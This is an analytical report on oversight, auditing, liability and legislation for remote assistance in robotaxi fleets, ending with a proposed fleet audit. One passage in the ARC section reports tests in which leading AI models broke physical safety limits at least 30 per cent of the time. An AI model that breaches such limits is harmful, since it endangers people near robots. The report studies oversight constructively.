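Even if a company keeps an excellent log of every override, nobody outside the company may ever read it. Outsiders who might check the log differ in what they can force the company to hand over, and most look only after something has gone wrong.

| Who checks | What they can compel | When they look | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid auditor | Only what the contract allows | When the company hires one | Whatever the company agrees to |
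| Regulator, such as NHTSA or a state permit office | Data and documents, backed by fines, recalls or loss of a permit | At any time, but usually after reports of trouble | Crash reports, recall notices and some correspondence, without trade secrets |
| Accident investigator (the NTSB) | Documents and testimony, but no changes to the product | After crashes and incidents it selects | A detailed report, often a year or two later |
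| Civil court | Records and sworn testimony | After somebody sues | Rulings and some filings, while settlements often stay secret |
| Congress | A committee can issue subpoenas, but a single senator can only ask | When members take an interest | Hearings, letters and reports |

Senator Markey wrote to the seven robotaxi and truck companies as an individual senator, so they could decline to answer his questions without penalty. The NTSB can demand answers but can only recommend changes. Federal law also keeps the NTSB's final reports out of lawsuits for damages, so an injured person's lawyers may have to prove many of the same facts again.

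The paid auditor has the least power but is the most likely to look before anyone gets hurt.

### Waymo's 2025 audit

Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. The auditor reviewed training and working practices and spent several days at a remote assistance site. It confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice published by AVSC, the industry consortium. Waymo also told Markey in a letter that the audit covered cybersecurity and checked whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving.

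The companies helped write the standard used in the audit. Aurora told Markey that it had "led the charge" within AVSC to define remote assistance as distinct from remote control. In an announcement by Waymo (2024), its head of safety best practices said the company had spent years informing industry best practices. This is common, because industry engineers write most technical standards. But it means the auditor used the industry's own distinction between advising and driving, and so could hardly have concluded, as Koopman does, that some assistants are in effect drivers.

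The audit report does not appear to be public. Waymo's summary does not identify which of its four sites the auditor visited, which matters because half of the assistants work in the Philippines. It also omits how many sessions the auditor examined, whether the auditor found any faults, and how often assistants gave wrong answers.

A month after the announcement, the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's assistants. TÜV SÜD had also reviewed Waymo's programme for police and fire crews in 2024, a year before some callers to the emergency hotline waited up to 53 minutes. An auditor visiting on a quiet day can confirm that a hotline has trained staff and a written procedure, but only a test with hundreds of simultaneous requests would show how it performs in a citywide emergency. The long waits therefore don't prove that the auditor was careless.

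### Intervention rates as trade secrets

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene. According to his office, all seven refused to disclose this figure, which Waymo's summary also lacks.

Waymo wrote that disclosing the rate would show competitors its engineering progress and expansion plans. May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies measure interventions differently. Nuro cited security and privacy concerns. Aurora offered Markey's office a confidential briefing, and Tesla offered to discuss other channels.

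May Mobility's point about comparison is the most convincing. Waymo's cars, for example, resolve most of their requests before anyone answers. The invented figures below show how this could distort a ranking.

| Per 1,000 miles | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help | 10 | 2 |
| Requests the car resolved before a person answered | 9 | 0 |
| Requests that needed an answer | 1 | 2 |

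Company A makes five times as many requests, but Company B depends on people twice as much. Publishing only the first row could also encourage companies to make their cars request help less often. A car that guesses whether a school bus is loading children would then look better in the statistics than one that stops and requests help.

But companies could avoid most of this by publishing all three rows with clear definitions. The competitive harm is probably real but modest. Motional disclosed how the reasons for its interventions had changed since 2022, and Waymo classed its ratio of assistants to cars as confidential in a letter that gave both numbers. A quarterly total would also be little use to an attacker. The case for secrecy is much stronger for operating manuals and detailed incident logs, which a company could show to a regulator in private.

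Secrecy also makes it harder to write sensible rules. The Reason Foundation criticised California's proposed minimum ratio of remote staff to cars for ignoring performance measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile. That criticism is fair, but legislators can't base a rule on figures that no company will give them.

A regulator that controls permits has more leverage. After the blackout, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, asked Waymo how many of its cars had stopped. Waymo at first claimed the figure was confidential. It disclosed the figure voluntarily on 30 January 2026, but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future (Waymo, 2026).

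The commission already defined a "stoppage event" as one in which a car stops for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these between noon and 11 p.m., among 829 cars that had driven in the affected area, so the city agency's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis was evidently a count of stops rather than cars. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which fits the 63 manual retrievals that the agency reported.

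The filing also shows that requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m. and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., which supports Koopman's criticism that it acted too late. Although Waymo did not disclose how long individual stops lasted and cautioned that some had ordinary causes, such as congestion, one question from a permitting body produced more useful numbers than a senator's 14 questions.

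### Can the word "assistant" remove liability?

If a remote assistant's wrong answer injures somebody, the victim needs someone to sue. Koopman argues in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* that the industry's terminology could leave nobody accountable.

The argument depends on the difference between two kinds of lawsuit. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, as a driver does by running a red light. In a product liability case, the victim typically has to show that the product was defective, which is expensive when the product is driving software. Koopman thinks car companies prefer product liability because victims are more likely to lose. If assistants aren't drivers, a company can argue that no person drove badly, which leaves the victim with only the harder product liability case.

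Koopman illustrates this with an imaginary vehicle that follows a fixed track, so that its driver only has to obey traffic lights:

1. A person on board works the accelerator and brake, mistakes a red light for green and hits someone. This person is clearly a driver.
2. The company moves the person to a remote office and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons.
3. The vehicle learns to handle most lights by itself. It asks the person for help only when it can't tell whether a light is red or green.
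4. The person's answer becomes one input to a machine-learning system, which has learned to go when the answer is "green".
5. The company changes the person's title to "remote assistant".

The last step gives the person a new job title but makes no technical change. Koopman argues that if the person was responsible for a wrong answer before that step, they are still responsible after it.

The example leaves out that a robotaxi given a wrong "green" should still brake for a pedestrian it detects, which makes the mistake less likely to cause a crash. But if a crash does happen, the assistant's mistake still helped to cause it.

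The newsletter Changing Lanes compares remote assistance to air traffic control, because the staff guide cars without steering them. This reasonable comparison gives the companies little defense against liability, since American courts have held the federal government liable for the negligence of its air traffic controllers, even though they don't fly the planes.

### American state law

State laws give Koopman's warning some support. Koopman describes Oklahoma's law as making the computer itself responsible, and objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can't be legally responsible for anything because it isn't a legal person. A 2017 Texas law named the owner of the driving system as the operator. In California, if nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator is whoever causes the technology to engage.

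These rules mostly determine who is responsible for a traffic violation. The Texas law, for instance, named an operator only to assess compliance with traffic and vehicle laws. Such rules don't necessarily prevent an injured person from suing for negligence, and the defendant doesn't have to be a driver. In general, anyone whose actions create a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care, and employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work. A victim could argue that an assistant carelessly told the car to go, or that the company had trained its assistants badly.

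The case becomes harder if the assistant works for a contractor. A company is generally not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, though a court might make an exception because Waymo directly supervises its contractors' work. The assistant and the contractor's records may also be in the Philippines, where an American court can't easily compel anyone to cooperate.

The victim would probably have a company to sue, so the claim that nobody would be liable goes too far. California requires manufacturers to have $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover. The more realistic danger is a slow, expensive case in which the company holds most of the evidence. This is a prediction, because there appears to be no published American ruling on an assistant's wrong answer.

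A law that treats remote assistants as drivers and holds only them responsible might punish the people with the least control over staffing, training and software. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### The British approach

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the government for how the vehicle drives. If no one on board is responsible for the vehicle, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

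Compensation comes mainly from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Suppose a remote assistant in Britain wrongly tells a robotaxi that a light is green, and the car hits a child. The family could claim from the insurer without proving that the assistant was a driver or that the software was defective. If a remote driver had been steering, the family could rely on the ordinary rules for careless driving and compulsory insurance. The assistant's job title might still affect who is punished, but it should have much less effect on whether the family is compensated.

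The 2024 act also makes it an offence for these companies to give the government false safety information or withhold information it requires, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. But the government planned to bring most of the act into force only in the second half of 2027 and left many of the operators' duties to later regulations. The British system looks better designed for victims but has hardly been tested.

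### The 2026 bills on remote staff

American legislators have focused on where remote staff work. The May 2026 draft of the federal BUILD America 250 Act would require all remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026).

California considered a similar rule for cars and then narrowed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly Transportation Committee both described versions of SB 1246 that required remote assistants, remote drivers and local technicians to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. According to a digest of the bill published by CalMatters and The Legal 500's summary of the signed law, the location and licence rules apply only to remote drivers. Waymo can therefore presumably keep its assistants in the Philippines,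 because it doesn't classify them as drivers.

A rule requiring staff to work in the United States would make it easier for American courts and investigators to question them. That is a better reason for the rule than the slightly shorter network delay. The rule would do little to prevent wrong answers, since the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was in Michigan.

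CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes a provision that would require manufacturers to have a written policy for detecting and responding to false control commands, and to designate a cybersecurity officer. An inspector can easily check that the policy exists, but would have to send a harmless false command to find out whether anyone notices it.

A broader federal rule may follow. The Legal 500 reports that the US Department of Transportation, in its September 2026 strategy, foresees an early step towards performance standards for automated driving. The strategy is not binding. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. A shared definition of an intervention would be a useful start.

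### A public right to pause a system

Another proposal would give outsiders a limited override of their own. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, applies it to automated power grids, public buildings and traffic signals. It has three levels:

| Who can pause the system | Maximum time | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | 4 hours | Immediate danger |
| Designated city official | 72 hours | Unfairness, poor accessibility or poor service beyond an agreed limit |
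| Civic board that includes community representatives | 30 days | Serious, lasting or systemic harm |

Any resident could ask for a pause. The system would then switch to a simpler fallback that engineers had already tested, and the city would publish a notice and a report.

The override comes with an audit method that starts before launch, when officials and community groups work through possible failures and agree on the limits. The software then runs in "shadow mode", making decisions without controlling anything. After an incident, reviewers record the causes, the people affected and the corrections.

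Mushkani tested the overrides in three computer simulations.

| Simulation | Without override | With override | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power shortage: share of demand unmet for protected customers, relative to others | 5.61 times | 0.69 times | Other customers lose 62 MWh instead of 27 |
| Heating during an evening programme for older people | 2 hours of discomfort | None | 77 kWh, about 1 per cent more energy |
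| Traffic signals: median pedestrian wait | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds | 6 seconds more average delay for vehicles |

All the data was synthetic, and the results follow largely from how Mushkani wrote the fallbacks. For example, one rule keeps the heating on until older people leave, so they stay warm.

The power simulation also shows that an override can move harm from one group to another. The total shortage stayed at 76.5 MWh, but with the override, other customers lost about 1.45 times as large a share of their electricity as the protected group did (1 ÷ 0.69). That ratio would exceed Mushkani's default limit of 1.2 if the limit were applied in reverse, to other customers' losses relative to the protected group's. The override may still be the right choice, because the protected customers have medical or accessibility needs.

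The simulations did not include people deciding whether to use the override, so they provide no evidence on whether a civic board would act in time or whether a rival company or an angry pressure group could misuse it. Mushkani consulted city staff and community organisations about the design, but the case for involving them in real decisions rests on argument.

For robotaxis, the most useful idea is the 72-hour pause. After the Fourth of July jam, San Francisco's mayor could only write to the state. A city official with the power to order a pause could have kept the cars out of the area for the next big event, and the time limit would have prevented the pause from becoming a permanent ban. The fallback would have to be something like "finish the trip and park".

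### Permission for one robot at one site

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose checking robots before they get more freedom, instead of pausing them later. Their proposal, short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, has three layers:

- *The AI model.* A laboratory or testing consortium checks whether the model respects physical safety limits.
- *The whole robot.* An independent body scores it on eight abilities, including whether it recognises when it should not act. If a care home resident asks for insulin, for example, a meal delivery robot should refuse and call a nurse.
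- *The job.* The site's operator and a named responsible person authorise one robot to do one type of task at one site.

In an invented example, a delivery robot has a weighted average score of 857 but scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, where the minimum is 750. The average alone would not show this weakness. Because the robot misses the minimum, it gets only conditional approval and starts work under supervision.

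To work more independently, the robot would need at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It would also have to follow its fallback procedure correctly at least 98 per cent of the time and have no serious unresolved incidents. The proposal makes greater autonomy depend partly on the intervention rate, which seven vehicle companies refused to disclose.

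The intervention limit is weaker than it looks, because it allows just one intervention in 400 hours. Suppose a robot really needs help twice as often as the limit allows, or about twice in 400 hours. If interventions happen independently of one another, the chance of seeing no more than one is:

- e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 41 per cent

Two in five such robots would pass this part of the test. A robot exactly at the limit would fail about 26 per cent of the time. A longer trial would distinguish between them better, but a care home might have to supervise the robot for months. The supervisor also decides when to intervene, so a manager eager to cut staff could improve the score by discouraging interventions.

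The evidence for the three layers is uneven. Eide and Holt cite tests by Google DeepMind in which every leading AI model broke safety limits at least 30 per cent of the time when it had to consider a particular robot's body, physics and images together. Those models date from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current ones. Nobody appears to have tried the full three-layer system on working robots. Eide and Holt's company, Wybe Labs, wrote the standards for the second and third layers, and they acknowledge that the thresholds are proposals that have not been empirically validated.

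Separating ability from permission is still valuable. A robot that works safely in a warehouse should not necessarily be allowed into a patient's room. The same could apply to the people who control robots, since an assistant qualified to answer questions about parked cars may not be qualified to move a car after a crash.

### A minimum audit for one fleet

An audit of override access doesn't need a new certification system. Suppose a company runs 500 robotaxis in one city. An outside auditor could do five things:

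1. *List every credential.* The company lists every employee, contractor and program that can command a car. The auditor makes a second list from the accounts and keys that the cars and servers actually accept. If the company lists 180 credentials and the auditor finds 184, the company has to explain or cancel the other four. They may be harmless test accounts, or they may belong to a former contractor.

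2. *Match the cars' records to the company's logs.* The auditor chooses the cars and copies their records directly, so that nobody can tidy them first. If one command in 100 is missing from the company's log, a random check of 300 commands has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one in 1,000 is missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Software should therefore compare all the commands it can.

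3. *Test revocation.* The company creates several test credentials and cancels them. The auditor then tries them on parked cars, some online and some that have been offline for a day, and measures how long they keep working. The auditor should also check the accounts of everyone who left in the past year.

4. *Run an emergency drill.* At a busy time, a police officer calls without warning and asks the company to move a car on a closed street. The auditor measures the time until the car has moved. Some drills should happen while the staff also face a flood of simulated requests. Even 20 successful drills are only modest reassurance, because a system that fails 14 per cent of the time would still pass all 20 about once in 20 attempts.

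5. *Publish counts.* The company publishes the results every quarter, using definitions set by the regulator.

The published table could look like this, with invented figures:

| Result for one quarter | Count |
|---|---|
| Credentials on the company's list | 180 |
| Further credentials the auditor found | 4 |
| Commands and answers in the cars' records | 61,200 |
| Entries missing from the company's log | 3 |
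| Longest time a cancelled credential worked | 40 minutes online, 26 hours offline |
| Time to move a car in 20 drills | Median 2 minutes, longest 19 minutes |
| Requests from cars | 400,000 |
| Requests that a person answered | 60,000 |
| Wrong answers in a random sample of 2,000 | 3 |

The three wrong answers in the sample of 2,000 suggest about 90 among the quarter's 60,000, though with so few cases the real number could easily be half or twice that. Reviewers should also check every answer that allowed a car to pass a school bus or a red light.

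A competitor could not learn how the driving software works from these figures. The full report, with names, locations and unfixed security flaws, could go only to the regulator. The regulator should choose the auditor and bill the company, because an auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

This audit could still miss a hidden channel that leaves no trace in a car's records. Monitoring all the network traffic of a few cars for a week would improve the chances of finding one, but a channel that nobody used that week might stay hidden. The full audit would probably cost too much for a hospital with ten robots. The hospital's own staff could list the credentials, test revocation and run a drill in a day or two, and the hospital could require the vendor to share an outside audit of the servers that all the vendor's customers use.
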